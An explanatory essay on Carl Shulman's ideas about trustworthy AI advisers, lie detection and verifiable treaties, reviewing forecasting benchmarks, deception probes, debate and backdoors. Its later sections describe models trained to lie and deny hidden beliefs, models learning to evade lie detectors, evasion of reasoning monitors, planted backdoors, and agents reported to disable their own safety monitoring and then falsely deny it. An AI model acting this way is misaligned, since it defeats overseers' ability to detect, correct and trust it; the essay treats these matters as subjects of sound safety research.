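# Carl Shulman on AI advisers, lie detection and verifiable treaties

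## What did Shulman claim, and where does lie detection come in?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies how advanced artificial intelligence would affect economies, governments and the balance of power between states. He has written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how society should treat digital minds, and with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong on races between AI developers.

Shulman talked with the podcast host Rob Wiblin for about six hours about the world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can do). 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released the conversation as two episodes in 2024. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* came out on 27 June and covers economic growth, conflict between states and the moral status of AI. Part 2 came out on 5 July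 and contains most of what Shulman says about politics, public knowledge and trust between rivals.

Both parts rest on the premise that AI has become cheap, outperforms people, and more or less does what its makers intended. The cost estimate comes from a comparison with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A computer that efficient could do an expert's work for less than a cent of electricity an hour. Shulman calculates in Part 1 that if solar panels captured 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, each person's share of the power could run about 50,000 such computers. The political argument would hold with fewer, as long as forecasters, investigators, auditors and fact-checkers, who are now scarce, cost almost nothing.

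Part of Shulman's premise is the condition that AI systems have the goals their makers meant them to have, which researchers call alignment. He doesn't take it for granted. In Part 2 he says his proposals for reliable machine reasoning work "if we've solved these other alignment issues". In June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how likely a forcible AI takeover was, and he answered one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

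### The chain of claims

Shulman talks through the argument without setting it out formally. It rests on five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. AI becomes very good at forecasting, and at questions that people now treat as matters of judgement.
2. People can show that a particular AI is honest, meaning that it reports its best estimate of the truth whoever that helps or hurts.
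3. Rival parties can each check this, either themselves or through someone they trust.
4. Citizens, officials and leaders act on the answers.
5. Businesses, parties and states make deals that they now refuse for lack of trust.

Wiblin suggested that no mind, however large, might be able to predict much of social life. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so there is a skill for AI to learn, and that the effort going into these questions would grow by many orders of magnitude. He said a developer could train this skill by taking a model whose data stop in 2021, asking it what happened in 2022, and rewarding accurate answers.

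Training a model to forecast recessions and other world-scale events is difficult because the world has only one history. A model rewarded for predicting the 2008 recession has also learned something about unemployment in 2008, so a later question about unemployment that year is no longer a fair test. Next year's outcomes for a million individual workers are largely independent of one another, so they give the model far more to learn from. Its forecasts of world-scale events would have to draw on skills it learned elsewhere.

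Shulman proposes an indirect test for questions that events will never clearly settle. Researchers would write a short set of rules for good reasoning, such as asking whether the verdict would change if the political sides swapped places. They would find out which rules make AI more accurate on questions with known answers, then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If the deceiver fails and an honest AI succeeds under the same rules, researchers have some reason to trust those rules on harder topics.

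Accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty, though. Shulman's example is a person who asks ChatGPT how the state should regulate OpenAI, which made it, and gets an answer that happens to suit OpenAI. His remedy relies on interpretability, which is research into a model's internal workings to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Computer scientists of the left and of the right would each train a model to predict the world, find its internal concept of what is actually happening, and read off the answer. If their models agreed, a bystander with no technical skill would have a reason to believe them, just as people can take some comfort in knowing that scientists of every religion accept plate tectonics. Shulman calls different parties' ability to trust an AI's honesty a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin". The argument assumes that the model has such a concept, that researchers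 can find it, and that separate teams will find the same one.

Shulman argues that political leaders could rely on AI advisers that their own allies had built or audited, and could change their behaviour without first persuading anyone else. He thinks the political effect would be enormous even if only 5 per cent of voters took such advice seriously and switched sides because of it. He discusses the COVID-19 pandemic at length as an example, arguing that trusted advice would have brought testing and vaccines sooner.

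The claim about deals has its fullest statement outside the interviews. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, put forward a long list of ideas that they describe as tentative and decline to endorse officially. Several bear on agreements:

- Honest AI could reduce self-serving bias. Military rivals who overestimate their own strength can end up in a war that costs more than either expected, and a shared, accurate estimate might stop them.
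- It could arbitrate disputes of fact. Some treaties are out of reach today because nobody can point to a clear, objective standard for what counts as a breach.
- It could carry out the agreement itself. A "treaty bot" is an AI that two parties build to enforce terms too dependent on judgement for an ordinary contract.

Bostrom and Shulman describe how the last of these could go wrong. If both parties build the bot together, the scheme fails if one plants a hidden flaw that the other can't spot. The weaker party could instead design the bot and let the stronger one inspect it, but then the weaker party must be able to build a good enough bot. Bostrom and Shulman also think AI will help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. They find it "less clear how much it can assist in bargaining", since some talks fail because one side gains from threats and brinkmanship, and better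 information doesn't remove that incentive.

### What he thinks is nearly certain, and what he thinks is hard

Shulman is most confident about what will eventually be possible. He told 80,000 Hours that any really advanced society will have very good forecasting and very good shared knowledge, just as it will have the germ theory of disease and quantum mechanics. He expects the problems of forecasting and shared knowledge to be "eventually solved by the advance of technology". He also expects people to be able to check an AI's honesty once the technology is mature. Each party could then train its own AI from textbook knowledge and get advice from it, so "that problem seems relatively easy".

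Shulman has no such confidence that people will use the technology. He worries that societies might suppress honest AI because it tells them things they would rather not know.

He also worries about the early period, when one company or country may be well ahead of the others. Those behind can't judge the leader's AI for themselves, and the leader won't want to hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because its bargaining power comes from them. Ordinary voters couldn't make sense of the weights even if they had them. Shulman calls these "the really hard cases" and proposes investing heavily in both technical tools and human institutions, including auditors whom each political faction trusts.

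This matters because the early years are when he most wants the deals. In Part 1 he told 80,000 Hours that AI could dominate economic and military power within one election cycle. Governments that want the option of regulating it would need to set up chip tracking, treaties and enforcement years in advance. So the verification he finds easy would come later than the agreements he finds most urgent. A reader could accept everything he says about the long run and still doubt that honest AI will arrive in time to help with a treaty on AI.

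When Wiblin asked whether AI might entrench falsehoods, Shulman said its combined uses would make things "much better or much worse". He described several ways they could get worse. Young-Earth creationists can find very few scientists to speak for them today, but cheap AI labour could give any fringe position a deep and polished literature. Believers might ask an AI to protect their faith or their politics from doubt. A regime might order AI to maximise its officials' loyalty, and later be led by people who really believe the propaganda. These could all lead to value lock-in, where a set of beliefs or values becomes fixed so that later evidence and reflection can no longer change it.

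Even so, his "actual best guess" is that the result comes out "hugely in favour of improved epistemology", with people largely agreeing on empirical facts where there are facts to agree on. He points out that few people want a service that openly promises to lie to them. The Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, which means "truth". He also notes that science won over much of the public even though powerful groups disliked its findings. He gives no probability for this guess, though he gave one for AI takeover.

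### Three meanings of "lie detection"

The phrase "lie detection" never appears in Part 2. It could mean three things: catching an AI that lies, exposing misleading claims by politicians and the press, or telling whether a person is lying. Shulman discusses the first two at length but says very little about the third.

Misleading public claims are a main theme of Part 2. Early in the interview, Shulman says AI could improve people's ability to "distinguish between truth and lies from politicians". He observes that news outlets mislead by choosing true statements that leave a false impression, for instance by reporting one crime after another by members of a disliked group. They rarely invent a source, because that is too easy to check. AI could measure how misleading an article is by predicting what it leads readers to believe about questions with known answers and counting the errors. A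 watchdog could run such checks on a billion claims, and newspapers could print a trusted AI's verdict next to the statements of the interested parties.

This method is closer to fact-checking than to lie detection, because it tests whether a claim is true, not whether the speaker believes it. A politician who sincerely makes a false claim would fail the check, and one who says something true while believing it false would pass.

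Shulman discusses AI lie detection, meaning finding out whether an AI system is saying something it internally represents as false, in both the 2023 interview and the conversation with Wiblin. In Part 2 he calls it interpretability, which would show what a model "actually believes". He also wants ways to find or disable backdoors, hidden dispositions that make a model behave differently when a secret signal appears. With Patel he uses the term "neural lie detectors" and describes how to test one. Researchers train an AI to say that the sky is green while a detector monitors it, and keep training to see whether the AI learns to evade it. If it does, governments know not to rely on that detector, and scientists know to build a better one.

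Shulman thought people had an advantage in detecting lies, since a liar has to keep inventing a consistent story, while someone telling the truth only has to remember what happened. Researchers can also retrain an AI each time they catch it lying, which no secret police could do to a human conspirator.

A single thesis running from AI advisers through lie detection to verifiable treaties would combine statements Shulman made in different places. He discusses advisers mainly in Part 2 of his conversation with Wiblin, and treaties in both parts and in the paper with Bostrom. He used the phrase "lie detection" in 2023, when he was talking about machines. Human lie detection, the use of instruments or AI to judge whether a person is lying, is a separate subject. The verification discussed in Part 1 involves inspecting models, code, training data and chips, not judging whether diplomats are lying.

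The 2023 interview has one short, discouraging exchange about lie detectors for people. Patel suggested that a man who got an electric shock for every detected lie would become a better liar. Shulman answered that polygraphs pick up "certain physiological signs that people can control", then went back to AI. At another point, Patel asked whether AI might offer some way to verify other parties' intentions. Shulman said, "There are a number of ways that could happen," but named none and returned to a scenario in which hostile AIs had already taken over everyone's computers. The next segment, "Can we coordinate against AI?", is about how such AIs might threaten or bribe governments.

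A later segment, "Using AI to solve coordination problems", is about governments learning what an AI is thinking, rather than what other governments are thinking. If researchers could show that a model was planning a takeover, every government would see the same danger and would expect the others to take it seriously too. Shulman told Patel that this helps with the opacity of people, because a government can see the danger its rivals face even if it can't see their private thoughts.

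Three other remarks come closer. In Part 2 he includes "trying to figure out the intentions of other states and leaders" among the judgements that AI could improve, which describes intelligence analysis more than polygraph testing. Bostrom and Shulman write of inspecting the motivations of AIs "or of humans, using biotech and other means", so that whoever gives the orders can have loyal agents. They also suggest that an AI might threaten privacy by accurately inferring someone's inner thoughts from public behaviour alone, but they don't connect this with treaties.

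## How would AI advisers that people can trust change politics?

Shulman's political argument starts with forecasting because forecasts are one of the few kinds of political advice that later events prove right or wrong. While training to predict events that happened after its existing data ends, a model could reason at length, do research and write code to simulate the problem.

The world's single history limits this training. A program learning the board game Go can play millions of separate games, but trade ties the world's economies together, so they provide few independent examples. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that even a superintelligent economist would learn far less from our one economy than from billions of planets with separate economies. He would therefore reserve the big historical surprises mainly for testing models, for instance by checking whether a model that knows only what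 people knew in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics.

Each political camp would train or audit its own AI system. An analyst can bias a result through many small choices, and a full account of what went wrong would be too long for most voters or ministers to read. But anyone can see whether the left's AI and the right's AI gave the same answer. Shulman calls that shared answer a Schelling point, a game theory term for a solution people can settle on without negotiating. He thinks such agreement would help most when a system contradicts its own side, as when Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, gives conservatives an unwelcome fact and ChatGPT does the same to progressives.

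Agreement between AI systems is evidence only if they could have given different answers. Two models trained on the same web pages can share the same mistake. Shulman's plan reduces this risk by rewarding accuracy about the world and by having each team inspect its model's internal workings. He accepts that a bystander who can't check any of this might still trust a deceptive system that its makers advertise as honest.

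### What politicians and voters would do differently

Shulman expects trusted advice to matter most where the evidence is inconclusive. When the evidence makes a claim 70 per cent likely, people who like the claim tend to treat it as certain, and people who dislike it tend to treat it as false. An estimate that both groups trusted would give them a common starting point.

Trustworthy AI advisers would also change who gets the blame. Today, a leader who rejects expert advice can usually find another expert. If everyone knew that "HonestGPT", Shulman's name for such a system, had recommended buying a vaccine early, a leader who refused would look much worse when things went wrong. A leader who followed the advice and paid for a vaccine that didn't work would be less embarrassed if the public could see that it was the best bet at the time. Nobody could safely misreport the advice, since anyone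 could run the system again and expose the error.

AI would make checking easy enough to cover people who now escape it. Wiblin suggested going back through newspapers and television transcripts to score thousands of pundits on their old predictions, which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has long wanted to do. Voters could ask AI advisers which party would leave them better off in four years, and which of their past troubles were the government's fault, such as a poor response to a hurricane rather than the hurricane itself.

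Shulman's figure of 5 per cent of voters is an illustration, and those voters would change the result only if they mostly moved in the same direction. They might do so if they were all judging which party had governed better. If each asked which party best matched their own values, they could split evenly and leave the result unchanged.

### COVID-19 with AI advisers

Shulman's longest example is the COVID-19 pandemic. The right-hand column of this table is conjecture throughout.

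| Stage | What happened, in Shulman's account | What he thinks trusted AI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | Experts knew from SARS and MERS that coronaviruses were a serious threat. | Governments would have spent up to $100 billion a year on prevention, including a global network to detect new diseases. |
| Wuhan | Local officials may have held back bad news to protect their careers. | Officials would have reported it, because following the AI's advice protected them from blame. National leaders would have had forecasts of the damage to the party. |
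| Early spread in the US | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped others from testing while its own test was failing. | The president would have seen the threat to his re-election and overruled the agency. |
| Vaccine development | Operation Warp Speed paid for mass production in advance, but on too small a scale. European governments haggled over prices. | The US would have spent at least ten times as much. Challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, would have saved months. |
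| Vaccination | Many American conservatives turned against the vaccines. | An AI that conservatives trusted would have shown them that refusal was killing their own voters disproportionately. |

The claim about prevention is the least speculative. Shulman puts the pandemic's damage at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic on that scale has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is about $100 billion a year. Spending $100 billion a year on prevention would be worthwhile only if it removed nearly all the risk, or if the risk were higher than 1 per cent.

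The Wuhan example requires much more. An AI would have had to recognise the danger from a few hospital cases, and a local official would have had to believe that superiors would accept "the AI told me to" as an excuse. The official's AI also serves the country's objectives, while the president's AI serves his re-election. The story ends well because, as Shulman tells it, a fast vaccine was good for both the president and the public, but an adviser that is honest about how to win elections won't always recommend good policy.

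### Can these questions be answered at all?

One objection Wiblin raised was that no amount of intelligence can settle some social questions without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, and that people who understood vaccine technology were more likely to expect a fast COVID-19 vaccine, while others relied too much on how slow earlier trials had been. He also thinks AI could transform politics even if it stayed much less reliable there than in chemistry, because the present standard is so low.

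In 2024 he said that language models weren't yet very good at forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench's questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates how they would do on newer questions.

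The forecasting platform Metaculus found a similar result in a separate contest with a fresh human team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points.

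ForecastBench's critics accept the scores but doubt that they measure political judgement. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the harder category, which draws on prediction markets, includes questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its examples are fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters' scores with the market prices ForecastBench had given them. No forecaster, human or machine, clearly beat the price. This also matters for Shulman's signal, because systems that copy the same price will agree without having worked anything out separately.

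Shulman also wants politicians to see how a policy will affect the public two, four or six years later. But ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after its makers submit it, so the system's first ranking covers only events a few weeks away. Much of the COVID-19 advice also answers "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the president overruled the CDC. We only see what follows from the choice he makes, so these answers can't be scored in the same way as ordinary forecasts. A good record on ordinary forecasts is still some reason to trust them.

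Testing on past events would give faster results over longer periods, but the system might see the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that narrowly beat superforecasters on old ForecastBench questions. Later information had leaked into a small share of its search results, which matters because the lead was so small.

AI has done worse on questions that events never settle. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and the test used only their strong, confident preferences. Across 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the one the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

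The margins of error are about ten points either way, and most models did little better than guessing. Two of these, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the world's best at general tasks, which suggests that this kind of judgement doesn't automatically come with other abilities. A reader of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model couldn't search the web, so both might do better with more time and resources.

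Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, which is as awkward for Shulman as the models' scores. When experts disagree that much, their opinions can't show whether an AI is right. Shulman proposes finding rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then trusting those rules on other questions, but *TASTE* doesn't test that.

### Would people believe the answers?

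Wiblin also doubted that a good record would win people over, since so many already distrust reliable sources. Shulman's main reply is that leaders can use advice from systems their own allies have checked, whatever the public thinks. He adds that readers who like to have their politics flattered also like to think of themselves as well informed, so some would switch to accurate sources if it became clear which ones those were.

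Some voters already take AI advice without proof that it is honest. The New Republic describes a Baltimore man who spent about 20 hours researching one ballot and one hour researching a later one with Claude. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) covered the trend for NPR just before the November 2026 US midterms.

The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voting logistics for a nonprofit. NPR's story included the test, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude made errors one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

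Election authorities publish the correct answers to such questions, so rival systems should easily agree. A voter who asked both Claude and ChatGPT would often have received different answers. That is still useful, because the voter can see that the matter needs looking up. The errors may have nothing to do with politics, and better access to current information might fix many of them. But people can't treat agreement between chatbots as a sign of truth on disputed matters while the chatbots still differ on registration deadlines.

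Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, although some AI summaries in search engines called for more caution.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by Forum AI. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained a factual error.
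- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) judged 29 per cent of answers to general election questions in English to be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 12 per cent could have seriously misled someone.

These figures come from different questions and standards, so they can't show whether chatbots are improving. Chatbots may also give different people different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by researchers who think it is too early to reach firm conclusions about bias. If Grok's answer depends on who is asking, there may be no single Grok answer to compare with ChatGPT's.

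Shulman's plan also needs partisans to give some weight to agreement between AIs. Researchers could test this by showing Republicans and Democrats a disputed claim with verdicts from Grok and ChatGPT. If two matching verdicts changed people's minds more than one did, that would be some evidence that partisans give weight to agreement.

### Politics as a contest for power

Wiblin said that while Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, his opponents could have asked their own AI how to delay it. Shulman answered that activists and much of the public would find such a plan horrible. He also argued that sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong people. His example is the accusation that Republicans in Congress created gridlock under President Obama and then campaigned on the lack of progress. If AI could show voters who had caused a failure, the tactic would stop working.

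That reply assumes voters consult an honest AI instead of one the saboteurs supply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI can argue for a position its operator has chosen, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically raised agreement with the assigned position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

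Most of the persuasive effect came from information. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The more persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When the prompt called for information, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by about 16 points, but that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across their experiments.

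The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. An honest adviser with as many facts to offer might therefore be just as convincing, which would support Shulman's case. But a listener may not be able to tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one, and the dishonest one takes few resources to build. The researchers made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having another model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

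The experiments probably overstate how much chatbots would affect an election. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and perhaps few voters would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. A 9-point change in agreement also doesn't mean that 9 per cent of votes would change.

The contest extends to which AI counts as honest. The New Republic reports that, under a proposal from the US Federal Trade Commission, companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. Such a policy could expose hidden bias, but it could also let the party in power decide what counts as bias. Shulman warns against this kind of arrangement in elections, where he wants both parties represented among the referees.

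### Flattery and value lock-in

Shulman concedes most to the objection that people prefer flattering news. He says that people who can choose their outlets pick ones that confirm their prejudices, and that many follow politics because they enjoy cheering for their team. Chatbots may also tell people what they want to hear. David Rand, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, gave an AI an hour-long video of a school board campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics endorsed the reasoning behind his choices. Even so, Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tends to reflect users' biases back at them.

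Shulman describes how this could lead to value lock-in. A believer notices that honest AI tends to weaken people's faith and asks for an AI that will protect it. That AI reasons normally about whether a program will run or a tap will turn on, but follows different rules about doctrine. One of its first tasks is to keep the user from thinking about how it works. An AI companion that talks with someone all day could do this gradually, and later technology might act directly on moods and emotions.

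Wiblin thought only a minority would want such a thing, and that most people he knows would find it creepy. He was more worried about governments imposing it. Shulman gives the example of a regime that uses AI to maximise loyalty, where the ruling party scores its members. The highest scores go to members who really believe the party line and change their beliefs whenever it changes. Shulman contrasts the leaders this would produce with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible.

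He imagines something similar in Iran. The ruling clerics see that some AIs weaken faith and others strengthen it, so they promote the second kind and use it themselves. They then compete to show the greatest devotion, and their views become steadily more extreme.

When Wiblin asked how to prevent this, Shulman joked that he had nothing, then suggested some partial measures. Researchers can explain how this kind of self-deception works, so that rulers who don't want to delude themselves can avoid it. Companies can refuse to supply powerful models to regimes that would use them for propaganda. But regimes can get around that refusal once developers release equally powerful models for anyone to download, and Shulman offered no solution to that.

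## Can anyone tell whether an AI, or a person, is lying?

Honest AI is of little use to a voter or a minister who can't tell it from dishonest AI. Shulman proposes two ways to check. Researchers could examine a model's internals to find what it represents as true, then compare that with its answers. Or they could make the model defend its answers under rules of evidence and cross-examination strict enough that a stronger model can't get a lie past a weaker judge. The second method would matter most to anyone without access to the model's internals.

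### Reading a model's internals

A language model produces each word by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these numbers while the model processes true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. If the probe works on new statements, it has found something in the model that correlates with truth. In 2023 Shulman told Patel that early work of this kind by Collin Burns was important, and that improving on it was an obvious next step.

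The best-known result since then comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They tested it on scenarios such as one where the model, playing a stock trader, hides insider trading from its manager. The probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

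In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran the method and found that the published code set the alarm threshold from single words instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught in one set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

In their main experiment, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie also work on models trained to lie. They built 13 models with hidden habits. One had learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It chose feminine endings when the user wanted a sentence in French. If the user asked about their gender directly, the model mentioned it in its reasoning but denied knowing it in its answer.

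The researchers scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers scored 81 to 85 per cent when the models were lying on instruction, but 50 to 65 per cent on models trained to lie. A fourth detector, an AI that read the models' written reasoning, scored 82 per cent on the trained models. The test favoured this detector because the researchers had used the same written reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

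Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 open models, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones, at least when the models were lying on instruction. This result is encouraging for Shulman, but they still conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think a weak detector could be useful as one of several auditing tools.

A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, ran eight earlier probes through three tests for this problem, and each probe failed at least one. In one test, the instructions called for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square ones. Nearly all the probes rated the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they were tracking whether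 an answer followed the instructions.

The researchers then trained a new probe on examples where truth and obedience conflict. It passed all three tests, and on Llama it ranked true answers above false ones about 98 per cent of the time, even when the model was playing a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They expect more false cues to turn up, and they did not test any model larger than 70 billion parameters.

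These failures weaken Shulman's plan for rival political camps to compare what their models represent as true. Several separate teams designed the earlier probes, but the same cue caused nearly all of the probes to fail, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

More testing won't settle the matter unless researchers have examples that they know are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers mostly lack such examples. In one benchmark, the instructions cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini wrote a dramatic scene that described the guard's posture. The benchmark counts that as dishonest, though a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't lying. In another case, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini kept to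 this so firmly that they think the instruction may have changed what it represented as true.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written the benchmark's prompts, and it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

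False reports also occur outside experiments designed to produce them. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. Investigators can check such a denial against computer logs. Political advice, however, depends on answers such as forecasts, and logs don't record whether a forecast was the model's best estimate.

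### Training against a lie detector

Shulman wanted researchers to find out whether an AI can learn to beat a detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran a version of that experiment. They wrote about 65,000 examples, each pairing a question with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Their scoring imitated human raters who prefer a lie unless a detector exposes it. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth scored 1, and a detected lie scored −1. They then trained small Llama models on the resulting preferences.

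With one training method, the model tried out answers of its own and learned from their scores. The trained model lied in 8 per cent of its answers when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, but in 93 per cent when the detector caught 57 per cent. Almost all the lies in the second case got past the detector. Another method used only the prepared pairs of answers, which gave the model less chance to discover what the detector missed. This method kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Penalising the model for drifting far from its original, honest version also helped.

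Shulman thinks it helps that developers can retrain an AI each time they catch it lying. These results suggest that this helps only if the detector is very good. With a mediocre detector, retraining can remove the lies it catches and leave the rest. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, well above the corrected figure of 73.2 per cent for the earlier probe. They used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the safe level could be different for a larger system.

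### Cross-examination by a weaker judge

Shulman's other route depends on arguments often being easier to check than to find. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof that a colleague can check in a week. Shulman told Patel that people can confirm many more things than they can do themselves.

A country behind in AI could use this against one that is ahead. Its weaker models would question the rival's stronger model and demand evidence for each step. The stronger model would have to register its predictions before an experiment, allow cameras to record the work, and give consistent answers to related questions. Researchers could test these rules against a deceptive model, as Shulman suggests doing for his rules of good reasoning.

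Shulman told 80,000 Hours about an early test along these lines by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer programs while the researchers tested procedures for keeping them out. The procedures helped but didn't stop every backdoor.

Most experiments on this idea use debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy didn't improve.

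That is a real gain, but the judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the other two, the critic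 had no clear advantage and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

In that study, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no difference. They may matter more while a model is still learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers used a judge's verdicts to train a model. When they weakened the judge but let the first debater answer its critic, the results nearly matched those from a stronger judge without that extra turn.

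A country that is behind would need a critic better than its own judge, and the best one available might be another copy of the rival's model. If both copies had the same hidden loyalty, they might argue about everything except the point that mattered. The experiments by Carro and by Elasky didn't test this. Their debaters shared no secret aim and argued for a position that the researchers had assigned or the model itself had chosen.

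The method should also work better for programs and proofs than for political forecasts, because a judge can run a program or check a line of a proof. A forecast may mislead just by stressing the wrong facts, without containing any false step.

### Why backdoors remain a problem

A model with a backdoor can give honest answers for years before anyone sends the secret signal. Until then, a lie detector may have no lie to find. Cross-examination has the same weakness, because the model can answer every question correctly.

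Wiblin suggested that two rivals could share all the training data, retrain the model from scratch and confirm that they got the same weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have deliberately planted flaws in open-source software, where anyone can read the code. He compared the problem to Windows, which Russia or China can search for American backdoors without being sure of finding them all. An AI system has more places to hide a backdoor, since someone could tamper with the training data or with the ordinary software that runs the model. If a backdoor came from the training data, retraining on the same data would reproduce it.

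Shulman said even a record of every change to the code and every team meeting might not be enough. It would still help, because a saboteur would have to keep more records consistent and would have more chances to slip up. He also wants research on methods that make a backdoor harmless without finding it, such as giving the model extra training or having several models vote on each decision.

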